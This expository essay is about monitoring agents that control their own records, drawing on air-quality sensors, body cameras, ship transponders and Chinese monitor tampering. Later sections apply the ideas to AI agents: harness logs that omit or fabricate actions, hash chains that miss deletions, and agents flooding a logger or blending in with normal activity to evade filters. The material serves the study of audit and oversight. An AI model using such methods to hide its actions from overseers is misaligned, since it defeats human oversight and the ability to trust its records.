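Mu and colleagues then ran the test on data from 2004 to 2015 for 1,359 sensors in 167 counties. All of these sensors were meant to run daily, at least in season. At the usual 5% cut-off, about 68 sensors would look suspicious by chance even if every agency were honest. About 159 did, so chance could account for roughly two in five of them.

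The direction of the results helps separate the two groups. Chance should produce as many unusual rises in sampling around alerts as unusual falls, but the excess consisted of falls. The researchers also applied a stricter standard, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It ranks the results from least to most probable under chance and accepts the first *k* only if the *k*-th has a probability of no more than 5% × *k*/1,359. For the hundredth sensor on the list, the cut-off is therefore 0.37%. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted cases to about 5%.

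Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the suspicious sensors. In the Phoenix area, 23 of 86 sensors failed the test, when about four would be expected to fail by chance. Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia had many sensors but very few suspicious ones. The test doesn't use location, so Mu and colleagues interpret the clusters as a sign of local government influence. The clusters are somewhat weaker evidence than they look, because sensors in the same city share alert dates and may share technicians. A single coincidence, such as a staff shortage during two alerts, could affect many of them.

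The evidence on motive is stronger. Sensors in counties violating the federal limits were 64% more likely to look suspicious than other sensors in the same state. Only the suspicious sensors lost more data in years of high pollution. None of the researchers' models could predict missing days from the weather, which could in principle both stop a sensor and trigger an alert.

EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies might be taking sensors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers reply that the sensors missed the peaks, which rules out well-timed maintenance but not maintenance that overran. Whether or not the agencies meant to miss the peaks, the reported average is too low, and the EPA has reason to ask them for an explanation. Most agencies don't seem to have exploited the allowance, since the sensors that passed the test ran as usual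 around alerts.

### Police officers and their cameras

Police officers who turn their own body cameras on and off are another of Mu and colleagues' examples of self-monitoring. Suppose an officer has 100 encounters with the public, uses improper force in four of them, and may leave ten unrecorded. If he can foresee all four, he can leave them unrecorded, and the footage of the 90 recorded encounters will show no improper force. But he may have only seconds of warning, whereas an air quality agency has a day. His camera is therefore more likely to record unplanned violence than planned violence.

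An officer may also start recording because an encounter has turned dangerous and he wants evidence to support his account. Recorded encounters could then involve more force than unrecorded ones even if cameras did not change anyone's behaviour.

A trial can avoid this problem by randomly assigning cameras to officers or shifts and counting every use of force, filmed or not. If officers still choose when to record, however, the trial measures the effect of carrying a camera they can switch off, not the effect of continuous recording. Even if force fell only in departments whose officers recorded everything, the recording might not be the cause. Compliance wasn't assigned at random, and departments whose officers follow a recording rule probably supervise them more closely in other ways too. A better test would randomise the rule itself, requiring officers to record throughout some shifts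 and letting them use their discretion in others.

### Ships that stop broadcasting

Captains of fishing vessels can often choose whether to broadcast their position. The automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder designed to prevent collisions, broadcasts a ship's identity, position and speed. Researchers and coast guards now also use it to track fishing. Most fishing vessels don't have to carry AIS, and switching it off is generally legal, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*. Some vessels also carry a government-mandated tracker that reports to the country where they are registered. Governments rarely share those data, so a foreign coast guard can lose track of a vessel that turns off AIS even while the vessel's own government still tracks it.

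A silent transponder may be out of range rather than switched off. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to isolate deliberate disabling in AIS data from 2017 to 2019. They excluded waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere with one another, and areas where satellites normally pick up ten or fewer positions a day from each vessel. They also excluded gaps shorter than 12 hours, which can arise when few satellites are overhead. They classed the remaining gaps as deliberate if the vessel had transmitted frequently in the 12 hours before it went silent. In a check against a labelled set of gaps from another satellite company, 86% of the gaps the method flagged were deliberate.

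They found 55,368 suspected cases, involving more than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters. The gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' activity. The lower figure counts at most two weeks of any one gap. Both figures exclude gaps as short as six hours and all gaps near the coast.

More than 40% of the hidden hours fell in four areas: next to Argentina's waters (16%), in the northwest Pacific (13%), next to the waters of West African countries (8%) and near Alaska (3%). Disabling was most common where refrigerated cargo ships loitered. These ships collect catches at sea, which saves fishing vessels a trip to port but can help them launder illegal fish. Disabling also peaked about 200 nautical miles from shore, where a coastal state's exclusive fishing rights usually end. The *Oyang 77* switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught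 the ship and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside it.

Many captains probably had lawful reasons. Tuna vessels that use large encircling nets often stopped transmitting near areas of pirate attacks off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea. Off Alaska, the vessels were mainly American trawlers that US authorities were tracking through the compulsory system, so they were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. The overseer lost nothing there because it had a second record that captains could not legally switch off.

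Even a secret transfer of fish may be legitimate. One vessel switched off its main transponder but left another running on its fishing gear, which revealed a meeting with a cargo ship. Both ships had permission for the transfer. Welch and colleagues can't determine which of the 55,368 cases were illegal, but a coast guard can use their findings to decide where to look.

Looking for repeat cases may also help. In *Now you see them*, Adkins (2026) describes research on more than 3,600 suspected disabling events off West Africa over three years. Eleven ships accounted for 73% of the "dark journeys", but Adkins doesn't make clear whether that means 73% of all the journeys or only of the 1,058 by ships registered in a foreign country for convenience. The first would mean about 240 journeys per ship and the second about 70, which is more plausible. Either way, a country with few patrol boats could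 start by inspecting those 11 ships.

### Ships that never broadcast

Deliberate disabling accounted for only 11% to 16% of the fishing activity that AIS missed in the northeast Pacific, according to *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*. Most of the rest had technical causes such as poor satellite coverage.

Other vessels don't appear in public tracking at all. Satellite radar can detect a ship whether or not it is transmitting, so it provides a second record that captains can't switch off. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* compared radar detections from 2017 to 2021 with AIS positions and found no match for 72% to 76% of industrial fishing, compared with 21% to 30% of other shipping. An overseer who pursued only the vessels that go silent would miss this much larger group, although many of them aren't required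 to broadcast.

Two papers in the same issue of *Science* seem to disagree about what the untracked vessels are doing. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (2025) detected industrial fishing in 47% of coastal marine protected areas. It found that 67% of the vessels detected there were untracked, and 80% in the most restrictive category of protected area. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (2025) found an average of one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in those areas at the moment a satellite passed, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. The density was low even when vessels that weren't broadcasting were considered, according to UC Santa Barbara's *satellites show strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*.

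Both papers can be right, since one emphasises the untracked share and the other the number of vessels. A protected area with ten vessels, eight of them untracked, has a higher untracked share but far fewer untracked vessels than an unprotected area with 90 vessels, 60 of them untracked. The papers also classify protected areas differently.

The untracked share is about the same inside protected areas overall as outside them, according to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*. This counts against captains switching off tracking mostly to poach in protected areas, because the share should then be higher inside. Untracked vessels also turned up in the protected areas of EU countries, where broadcasting is compulsory, so a legal duty to carry a recorder doesn't ensure that it is running.

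Seabirds can provide another record that captains don't control. Researchers fitted gannets and Balearic shearwaters with microphones and GPS trackers to listen for vessels. According to the University of Oxford's *Unseen but not unheard*, at least a third of the gannets' detections and more than a tenth of the shearwaters' matched no public tracking signal. The study involved only seven gannets and four shearwaters. 侯 (2026), in *海鸟做“侦探”，揪出未播报位置的渔船*, notes that it missed some vessels, falsely detected others, and revealed little about what the vessels were doing.

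### Giving the recorder to somebody else

If an agent misuses its control of a recorder, the obvious remedy is to give control to a third party. China tried this with its national air quality monitoring stations, which cities ran until 2016. The central government judges city leaders partly on pollution, and some cities sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the sampling equipment.

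In 2016 the environment ministry handed almost 1,500 stations to six private firms. It chose the firms by national tender, spread each firm's stations over several provinces, and paid the operating costs itself. The cities could no longer legitimately touch the equipment or pay the firms for running it. But they could still buy other things from the firms, such as services for their own local monitoring stations.

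In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) examined 431 contracts that local environment bureaus signed with the six firms. They looked at pairs of cities and firms that did business at least once between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city signed a contract with a firm in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points more if the firm ran that city's stations than if it didn't. The average chance before the reform was 12.5%. The increase came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion.

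After cities signed their first contracts with their own monitoring firms, reported fine-particle levels fell by about 6%, but satellite estimates for the area within 10 kilometres of the stations didn't change. The cities also became less likely to penalise polluting plants within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with plants 30 to 45 kilometres away.

Satellites are an imperfect check on this. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Yang, 2026), a set of comments on the paper, points out that a city might move polluting activity from within 3 kilometres of a station to slightly farther away. The station would correctly report cleaner air, while a satellite average over 10 kilometres would stay the same. Local clean-ups have some precedent. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that pollution near China's automated monitors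 fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away.

The satellite series in the main analysis is even coarser than Yang assumes in the objection. Its original grid squares are roughly 55 kilometres across, and Fisman and colleagues interpolated the finer values. But they also checked satellite measurements of haze on a 1-kilometre grid and found no change within 5 kilometres of the stations, so a real clean-up would have to be very local.

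The drop in reported pollution after a contract was smaller in wetter periods, as we would expect if somebody was spraying water around the stations. Spraying achieves less when rain has already cleaned the air.

Yang also suggests that the contracts may be innocent, because a city may find it easier and cheaper to hire a firm that already works there. This could explain the purchases, but not why the readings fell afterwards while the satellite estimates stayed flat. Collusion certainly happened in at least one city, Linfen, in 2018. People blocked sampling inlets, sprayed sensors and blew air at them with fans, cutting the readings by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including environment officials and staff of the monitoring firm. The former head of the environment bureau went to prison for two years, and the firm lost its qualification.

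Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in the more polluted cities that signed such contracts. That range is very rough because they took their estimate of the benefit from a study of an earlier step, the introduction of real-time monitoring. Yang thinks the reform still helped, since cities could previously tamper without giving anything in return and now have to sign a contract to do it.

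When the ministry outsources the recorder, the monitoring firm also becomes an agent, with its own deterrence threshold. Suppose the firm can gain a local contract worth 1 by falsifying data, and would lose 20 if the ministry caught it. Falsifying pays if the chance of being caught is below 5%. So the ministry has to check the firm too, but much less often than it would have to check a city that faced only a small penalty. It could also forbid cities to buy from the firm that monitors them. Fisman and colleagues raise this possibility but warn that it might discourage firms from bidding for the monitoring work.

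## What a missing record proves

Records go missing even when the agent doesn't control the recorder, because equipment fails and, as in Linfen, people interfere with it. The overseer then has to decide how strongly a gap counts against the agent.

### How suspicious is a gap?

Suppose an agent commits a violation in 1% of periods and leaves a gap in the record in 60% of those. In periods without a violation, faults and maintenance cause a gap 2% of the time. Over 10,000 periods, the 100 with violations produce 60 gaps and the other 9,900 produce 198. A period with a gap therefore has a 60/258 chance of containing a violation, or 23%. If a better recorder cuts the 2% rate to 0.2%, the periods without violations produce only about 20 gaps, and the chance rises to 75%.

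This is an application of Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

odds after seeing the gap = odds before × (gap rate in violations / gap rate in innocent periods).

The odds start at 1 to 99. A missing record multiplies them by 30 if the recorder loses 2% of records, and by 300 if it loses 0.2%. A more reliable recorder therefore loses fewer records and makes each missing record stronger evidence.

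A missing record can multiply the odds of a violation by at most 1 divided by the rate of innocent gaps, even if violators always leave a gap. The sensor on the Jersey City firehouse normally lost 12% of days, so one missing day could multiply the odds by at most 8.3, raising a 1% probability of a violation to less than 8%. A pattern of gaps over many alerts can be much stronger evidence, but only if the innocent causes don't repeat too. If one broken pump causes ten missing days, they provide closer to one gap's worth of evidence than ten.

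The innocent rate should be the rate for the same kind of gap. Mu and colleagues list maintenance, calibration, staff shortages and power cuts among the ordinary causes. Agencies also test some sensors every two weeks with gas of a known concentration, and if a sensor fails, they delete its readings since the last test it passed. This produces long gaps unrelated to the weather, so it doesn't explain a two-day gap that coincides with a forecast peak.

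The 60% isn't fixed either, because an agent that knows gaps look suspicious may leave fewer of them. If it left gaps in only 2% of its violations, the overseer could learn nothing from a gap but would have the other 98% of violations on record.

### Why silence can look like the worst case

Sometimes the record exists and the agent decides whether to show it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) argues that under certain conditions the agent has to show everything. His example is a seller of closed boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or state a minimum, such as "at least three", but can't lie. A buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have said so. A buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six. The economist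 Paul Milgrom published the same result in 1981.

The same argument applies to monitoring. Suppose that agents' conduct scores are spread evenly between 0, the worst, and 1, the best, and that each agent holds an accurate record of its own conduct. The overseer treats each agent according to her best estimate of its score. If nobody shows a record, she estimates 0.5 for everyone, so every agent above 0.5 gains by showing its record. The rest now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 show theirs. This continues until only the worst agent is left, and it has nothing to gain by showing its record. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it gives the overseer virtually every record without her having to demand any.

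Unravelling depends on several premises, and each can fail:

- **The agent can't lie.** Grossman assumes that the seller guarantees each statement and that anyone can check it afterwards at no cost. Buyers treat a statement without a guarantee as silence.
- **Showing the record costs nothing.** If it costs 0.1, every agent below 0.2 stays silent. An agent at exactly 0.2 would be left with 0.1 after paying, which is also the average of the silent agents. Lost secrets are a cost too, as for the trawlers off Alaska that were probably hiding good fishing grounds.
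- **The overseer knows that the agent has a record.** Otherwise the agent can claim that it has nothing to show.
- **The overseer notices the silence.** Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, model a firm whose product may have an undesirable feature. The more consumers there are who don't know that such a feature is possible, the less likely the firm is to disclose it.
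- **The overseer acts on the silence.** As noted earlier, the EPA in practice doesn't, so an area with too little data has little reason to fill the gap.

### When some agents really have no record

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, dropped the premise about the overseer's knowledge in 1985. Suppose that a share *n* of agents have no record, purely by chance, and can't prove it. The silent agents are now a mixture of these and the ones that are hiding something. An agent with a record shows it only if its score is above the overseer's estimate for silent agents. Call that cut-off *t*. Agents without a record average 1/2, and agents that hide one average *t*/2, so

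*t* = [*n* × 1/2 + (1 − *n*) × *t* × *t*/2] / [*n* + (1 − *n*) × *t*],

which simplifies to *t* = √*n* / (1 + √*n*).

| Agents with no record | Others hide scores below | Silent agents per 1,000 | Of these, hiding a record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.31 | 447 | 247 (55%) |
| 2% | 0.12 | 141 | 121 (86%) |
| 0.2% | 0.04 | 45 | 43 (96%) |

Even a few genuine recording failures give cover to many agents with something to hide. The cut-off depends on the square root of the failure rate, so reducing that rate from 20% to 2% lowers the cut-off only from 0.31 to 0.12.

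This harms agents whose recorders fail by accident. Their conduct averages 0.5, but the overseer treats them as if it averaged 0.31. The harm grows as recorders become more reliable, because the overseer's estimate then falls further, for example to 0.12.

An agent that doesn't yet know how it will behave has a reason to keep a working recorder. If 20% of agents lack a record, it can expect a score of 0.55 with a record, which it can show or hide, and 0.31 without one. An agent that already plans a violation has a reason to make the recorder fail. If it can do so, Dye's assumption that records go missing by chance no longer holds.

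### Rules for filling the gap

Regulators often use a fixed rule for missing data instead of estimating guilt case by case. To compare possible rules, suppose two power plants each run for 100 hours and lose the readings for ten of those hours. With pollution controls on, both emit 100 units an hour. During the gap, one plant keeps its controls on, while the other switches them off and emits 1,000 units an hour. The highest reading in each plant's records is 150 units an hour, and the most either could emit is 1,200 units an hour.

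| Rule for the ten missing hours | Reported total | Error at the honest plant (true total 10,000) | Error at the dishonest plant (true total 19,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore them and average the rest | 10,000 | 0 | −9,000 |
| Fill in the average | 10,000 | 0 | −9,000 |
| Fill in the highest past reading | 10,500 | +500 | −8,500 |
| Fill in the highest possible value | 21,000 | +11,000 | +2,000 |

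As with the EPA's missing days, the top two rules give the same result.

Both plants leave the same record, so no rule can treat them differently. Filling the gap with the highest possible value removes any gain from hiding emissions, but it more than doubles the honest plant's total. The overseer has to choose which error to accept. The best guess about a typical gap may be a poor choice if it rewards agents for creating gaps.

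The US Acid Rain Program uses a sliding scale. Power plants in the programme need tradable allowances for the sulphur dioxide they emit, so a higher figure costs them money. Instruments in the chimneys measure emissions continuously, and the plant has to fill in any missing hour itself. The scale for sulphur dioxide appears in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, part of the online code of US federal regulations:

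| Share of operating hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
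| Below 80% | Highest possible concentration | The same |

A plant that rarely loses data can fill in a short outage with a lenient estimate, but one that keeps losing data has to fill in worst-case values. A plant can also avoid filling in data by installing a certified backup instrument and using its readings.

In a podcast interview with Resources, Zou said that data availability in the programme was well above 90%. Mu and colleagues report a belief that the harsh substitute values explain its near-perfect compliance. Those values do give an incentive to comply, but a high rate alone doesn't show how much of it the rule caused.

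### When the past maximum is too low

Filling a gap with the highest past reading works only if the recorded past includes conduct as bad as whatever the gap may hide. If an agent has hidden every bad hour so far, the highest reading comes from its good hours and understates what it hid. The dishonest plant in the example ran its controls whenever the instrument was working, so its highest reading was 150, while its hidden emissions were 1,000.

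The lenient end of the sliding scale has the same weakness. A plant that runs all year can lose 5% of its readings, or 438 hours, and still fill each short gap with the average of the hours on either side. If it turned off its pollution controls only during those gaps, the averages would come entirely from clean hours.

eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* closes this route for plants that have add-on pollution controls. They may use the sliding scale only for hours in which other records show that the controls were working properly. For any other missing hour, they have to enter the highest possible concentration or a reading from a certified instrument that measures the gas before it reaches the controls. Neither figure depends on how well the plant behaved while the main instrument was on. The plant keeps the records of its own controls, though, so the rule still relies partly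 on the agent's word.

Outdoor air pollution has no obvious maximum value, but other sensors are often nearby. Mu and colleagues estimated missing fine-particle readings from sensors within 20 miles, giving closer ones more weight. The method explained 81% of the variation when tested on days that had readings. At the sensors that had looked suspicious around pollution alerts, they estimated that 23% of the missing days were above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the annual limit, and 2.7% were above the daily limit of 35. The missing days at these sensors had more very high values than the recorded days, while at the other sensors the missing and recorded days looked similar.

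The method could fill only 39% of the missing readings, because the rest had no working sensor close enough. It can also fail where one agency runs all the sensors in a city and can shut down several at once. Mu and colleagues suggest using the estimates to trigger an investigation, which requires less accuracy than a final verdict.

### What a court needs before it assumes the worst

US federal courts are more cautious than the Acid Rain Program. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party to a civil case should have kept emails, logs or other electronic records but lost them because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only what is necessary to repair that harm. The judge may presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the party, or let the jury presume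 it, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of them and wasn't just grossly careless.

In the example with 258 gaps, 198 were innocent, so a judge who assumed the worst about every gap would be wrong in about three cases out of four. The intent requirement makes her look for evidence of why the record is missing, such as a deletion that removed only the relevant week. That evidence matters in court because a presumption can decide the whole case. The reason doesn't matter under the Acid Rain Program, because its rule only sets how many allowances a plant must hold, and every plant knows the rule in advance.

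### Claims that no rule can settle

More careful reading of the records would not have helped with the two power plants. Zhao proves a general version of this. A rule that judges claims from the records alone is *sound* if it never declares a true claim false or a false claim true. If two histories leave the same records and a claim holds in only one of them, a sound rule must leave the claim undecided. Its verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both histories, and either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them.

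A sound rule therefore needs three verdicts. For a claim that every action in some period followed a policy, they are:

- **Supported**, if the evidence shows that the records include every action and that each one complied.
- **Contradicted**, if the records establish at least one violation.
- **Undecidable**, in all other cases. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the question.

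A claim can be undecidable even when one answer is more likely than the other. With the better recorder, a gap implied a 75% chance of a violation, and the claim of compliance would still be undecidable. An overseer can reasonably open an investigation at 75%, but if she announced a violation for every such gap, she would be wrong in one case out of four.

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents. Under the firm's policy, a person must approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and the approval must name the recipient and the file. A separate server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries. The firm claims that every such email in March complied.

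| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | The agent's log, the approval and the delivery all match | This email complied |
| Second | A delivery, and no approval in a complete approval log | A violation, so the March claim is contradicted |
| Third | No approval, but the server lost its log for that hour | Undecidable |

One violation refutes the claim about March, even if half the other records are missing. A compliant email shows nothing about the other emails, so to prove compliance the firm has to account for every email, including any that might not be in its logs. Missing records therefore weaken a claim of compliance far more than a claim of violation.

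Proving a violation can still require a complete record of some events. Neither the second nor the third email has a recorded approval, and the findings differ only because the approval log is complete in one case and not in the other. The complete record is needed because the violation is the absence of an event, here an approval. If the policy banned emails to a certain address, one reliable delivery record would be enough.

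An agent that expects to be caught would much prefer an undecidable verdict to a contradicted one, so the overseer needs a way to respond to undecidable cases without proving what happened. Zhao advises auditors to report a lost log as a failure of record-keeping, separately from the verdict. The overseer could also penalize every gap in the record. In channel A of the three-channel example, an agent that switches the recorder off gains 8 from a violation, so a penalty of slightly more than 8 per gap would deter it. An honest agent whose recorder fails 2% of the time would lose about 0.16 per occasion on average, and one whose recorder fails 0.2% of the time would lose about 0.016. The penalty is therefore easier to justify when recorders rarely fail by accident.

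### A valid signature on an incomplete log

Penalizing gaps works only if the overseer can see them. A sensor that should report every hour leaves an obvious gap when it stops. But an email log has no expected number of entries, so the agent can leave out an email without creating a visible gap.

Companies often protect logs with a *hash chain*. Each entry includes a short code, the hash, computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Like a digital signature, the chain protects a log's integrity but not its completeness. If the agent never writes an entry, the next entry includes the hash of the last one written, so all the hashes still match.

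A hash chain also doesn't fully protect entries that were recorded. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A log that has lost its latest entries therefore looks like a log that was always shorter. Somebody with full control of the system could also rewrite the log from any point and recompute the hashes. To detect either change, an outside party has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. That protects what the agent has already submitted, but can't reveal an action that it never logged.

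In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied *harnesses*, the software that runs an AI agent, carries out its actions and records what it did. They had a harness keep a false record in 28 test runs, with 14 omissions and 14 fabrications. The harness's own hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

The fabrications also matter for Zhao's proofs, which assume that an agent may leave actions out of its log but never records one it didn't take. If an agent can do both, an entry in its log doesn't even prove that the action happened.

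### Can a careful reader tell?

Dai and colleagues also gave 115 altered records and the 115 originals to readers who had no second log to compare them with. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

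These accusations are unreliable when falsification is rare. If 1% of records are false, then by Bayes' rule a record accused by the first model has a 9% chance of being false. A record accused by the second model has a 2% chance, only slightly above the base rate.

The outside log did much better in a test where the researchers fixed every rule before the records existed. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. With only 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%. At that rate, a record that raised an alarm would have only about a 22% chance of being false, again assuming that 1% of records are false. But the comparison identifies the entry that doesn't match, so somebody can check it.

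An earlier test, which used records from runs with a different AI model, gave weaker results. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. They reduced the 37 to one by adding exemptions after reading the records. An overseer who adopts the method will probably need some time to learn which mismatches occur in unaltered records in her own system.

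Records are sometimes incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. One widely used harness, run unmodified, left some of the agent's requested actions out of the record in 19 of 28 runs. The harness had rejected them for reasons such as an invalid format, and it recorded neither the requests nor the rejections. The records still looked complete.

### Comparing two records

The outside log is an example of a second writer. It records the harness's exchanges with the AI model and its actions on the computer, which the harness can't avoid if it is to do anything. Dai and colleagues compare the two logs. An entry found only in the outside log suggests an omission, and one found only in the harness's record suggests a fabrication. Financial auditors make the same pair of checks when they test whether a company recorded every transaction and whether every recorded transaction took place.

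The party that ran the tests also kept the second record, an outside log, and could in principle have rewritten the log. The researchers therefore retrieved the AI provider's own copies of all 708 exchanges in one set of runs, and every copy matched the log exactly. Without a third copy like this, an outside auditor has to trust whoever keeps the second record.

A second writer doesn't need access to the agent's equipment. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed its own air monitor and posted the readings every hour, giving residents information they had not had before (*U.S. embassy AQ data halt*, from the clean-air research centre CREA). But a second writer has its own interests and budget. In 2025 the US State Department said it would stop publishing its air pollution data from around the world (Feng 2025, *State Department says it will stop publishing global air pollution data*).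 Where the embassy's readings were the only independent ones, nobody can now check the official figures against them, whether or not those figures are accurate.

Even two complete and honest comparisons can't reveal an action missing from both records. If the causes of gaps in the two records are unrelated, the overseer can at least estimate how many such actions there are. Suppose the agent's log lists 90 emails and the gateway's log lists 80, with 72 in both. The agent's log contains 72 of the 80 emails in the gateway's log, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all the emails, there were 100. The two logs together list 98, so about two emails are in neither.

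This works when records go missing by accident. Now suppose the agent also uploads ten files to a website and leaves the uploads out of its own log. The uploads don't pass through the mail gateway, so both logs look the same as before and the overseer's estimate is still two.

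## What recording costs and which logs get cut

The overseer could find the missing uploads by adding a log of web traffic, but each new log adds to the overhead. To offset this, she may want to drop a log that has never helped her catch anybody, which can be a serious mistake if the agent notices.

### Five kinds of overhead

*Capture* means installing recorders, paying for licences and keeping everything running. Much of this cost stays the same however little the overseer records. For example, the EPA saved only about half the cost of daily air sampling by sampling one day in six.

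Recording also slows a computer down, because it has to write an entry for each action. Suppose an entry takes 5 microseconds. A program that takes 1,000 recorded actions a second then needs 0.5% more time, and one that takes 100,000 needs 50% more. The delay depends on the number of actions, not their importance, so engineers have most reason to stop recording the busiest channels. The computer can save time by holding entries in memory and writing them in batches, but a crash then destroys the latest ones. If entries arrive faster than the recorder can write them, it has to delay the program or lose some entries. An agent could exploit this by taking many harmless actions around one it wants to keep out of the log.

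Storage costs depend on how long the overseer keeps the record and how quickly she needs to search it. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021) ordered US federal agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. An agency that logs 1 terabyte a day would eventually hold 365 terabytes in active and about 550 in cold storage.

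Young also required 72 hours of packet capture, which is a copy of everything that crosses a network. A link that carries 1 gigabit a second produces about 32 terabytes of data in that time. According to Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies, later acknowledged "technical and operational obstacles" and gave agencies an ordered list of priorities. The copy helps only if somebody notices an intrusion within three days. In the Microsoft email intrusion of 2023, a month passed between the first known access and the first detection.

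Reviewing alerts takes staff time. The hospital that Yan and colleagues studied had about 460 alerts a day. If each took ten minutes to check, the hospital would need about ten full-time staff, who would spend most of their time on false alarms.

Finally, recording reduces *privacy*. Young's catalogue of required logs includes the web pages staff visit, and its example of what a mail server should record includes each email's subject line and attachment names. An intruder who gains access to these logs learns a great deal without opening any mailboxes.

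### Valuing a log by past incidents

People usually decide whether a log is worth keeping by comparing its overhead with the damage they estimate it prevented, based on the incidents it helped catch. This is reasonable for accidents, because a disk doesn't fail more often when nobody is recording disk failures. It goes wrong with an agent that knows about the log, because dropping the log changes where the next incident happens.

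Take the three-channel example, where a violation gains the agent 8 in A, 4 in B or 2 in C and the penalty is 8. Suppose that recording any one channel all the time costs 1, and that a record arrives in time to prevent the damage. An unrecorded violation does 10 worth of damage in A, 5 in B and 0.1 in C. The overseer covers each channel she chooses to just above its deterrence threshold:

| Channels covered | Overhead | Agent's response | Damage | Total cost |
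| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Violates in A | 10 | 10 |
| A | 0.50 | Violates in B | 5 | 5.50 |
| A and B | 0.83 | Violates in C | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| A, B and C | 1.03 | Stays honest | 0 | 1.03 |
| B and C | 0.53 | Violates in A | 10 | 10.53 |

An overseer who logs all three channels records no violations, so judging by past incidents, none of her logs appears to prevent anything. Dropping the log for channel A would save the most on recording but raise her total cost from 1.03 to 10.53.

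The same test overstates the value of new logs. An overseer who records nothing loses 10 through A on every occasion, but logging A would save her only 5 of that, because the agent would move to B.

A better test compares whole coverage plans. For each plan, the overseer works out what the agent would do in response, and she chooses the plan with the lowest total of

overhead + expected damage from accidents + expected damage after the agent has responded.

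Past incidents still predict the accidents well. The corrected test can also justify cutting a log. Dropping the log for C lowers the total cost from 1.03 to 0.93, even though the agent then violates there every time, because deterring the violations costs more than the damage they do. The overseer can then reduce coverage to 0.38 in A and 0.17 in B, which is still enough to make the agent prefer C, and her total cost falls to about 0.65.

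Predicting how the agent will respond to a cut is the hard part, since the overseer has to know how useful each channel is to the agent and whether it will find out about the cut. A list of known attack methods helps by drawing her attention to attacks she hasn't suffered yet. CISA now tells agencies to measure their coverage against such lists, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells logging services. But the lists come from attacks that somebody has noticed, so they probably under-represent methods that leave no record.

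### Three ways to thin a record

An overseer who can't keep every log entry can drop whole categories, keep only the entries that look suspicious, or keep a random sample.

Dropping a whole category of logs saves the most, because nothing in it has to be captured, stored or reviewed, and capturing it no longer slows the system. But an agent that learns which category was dropped can act there freely, however severe the penalty. The overseer also loses the record of every honest fault in that category, including faults that recur daily. Other logs may become less useful too. For example, a log of network addresses doesn't identify a computer if nobody recorded which computer had which address at the time.

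Keeping only suspicious entries saves storage and review time, but the computer still has to examine every action. An agent that knows about the filter can avoid it by making its conduct look ordinary. CISA (2024) warns that more intruders are "living off the land", or using the tools already installed on a system instead of bringing their own. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that the hackers in the Microsoft case sometimes worked through servers near their targets, probably to blend in with normal traffic. The filter also misses honest faults that nobody thought to include in it, and those that develop so slowly that no single entry looks odd.

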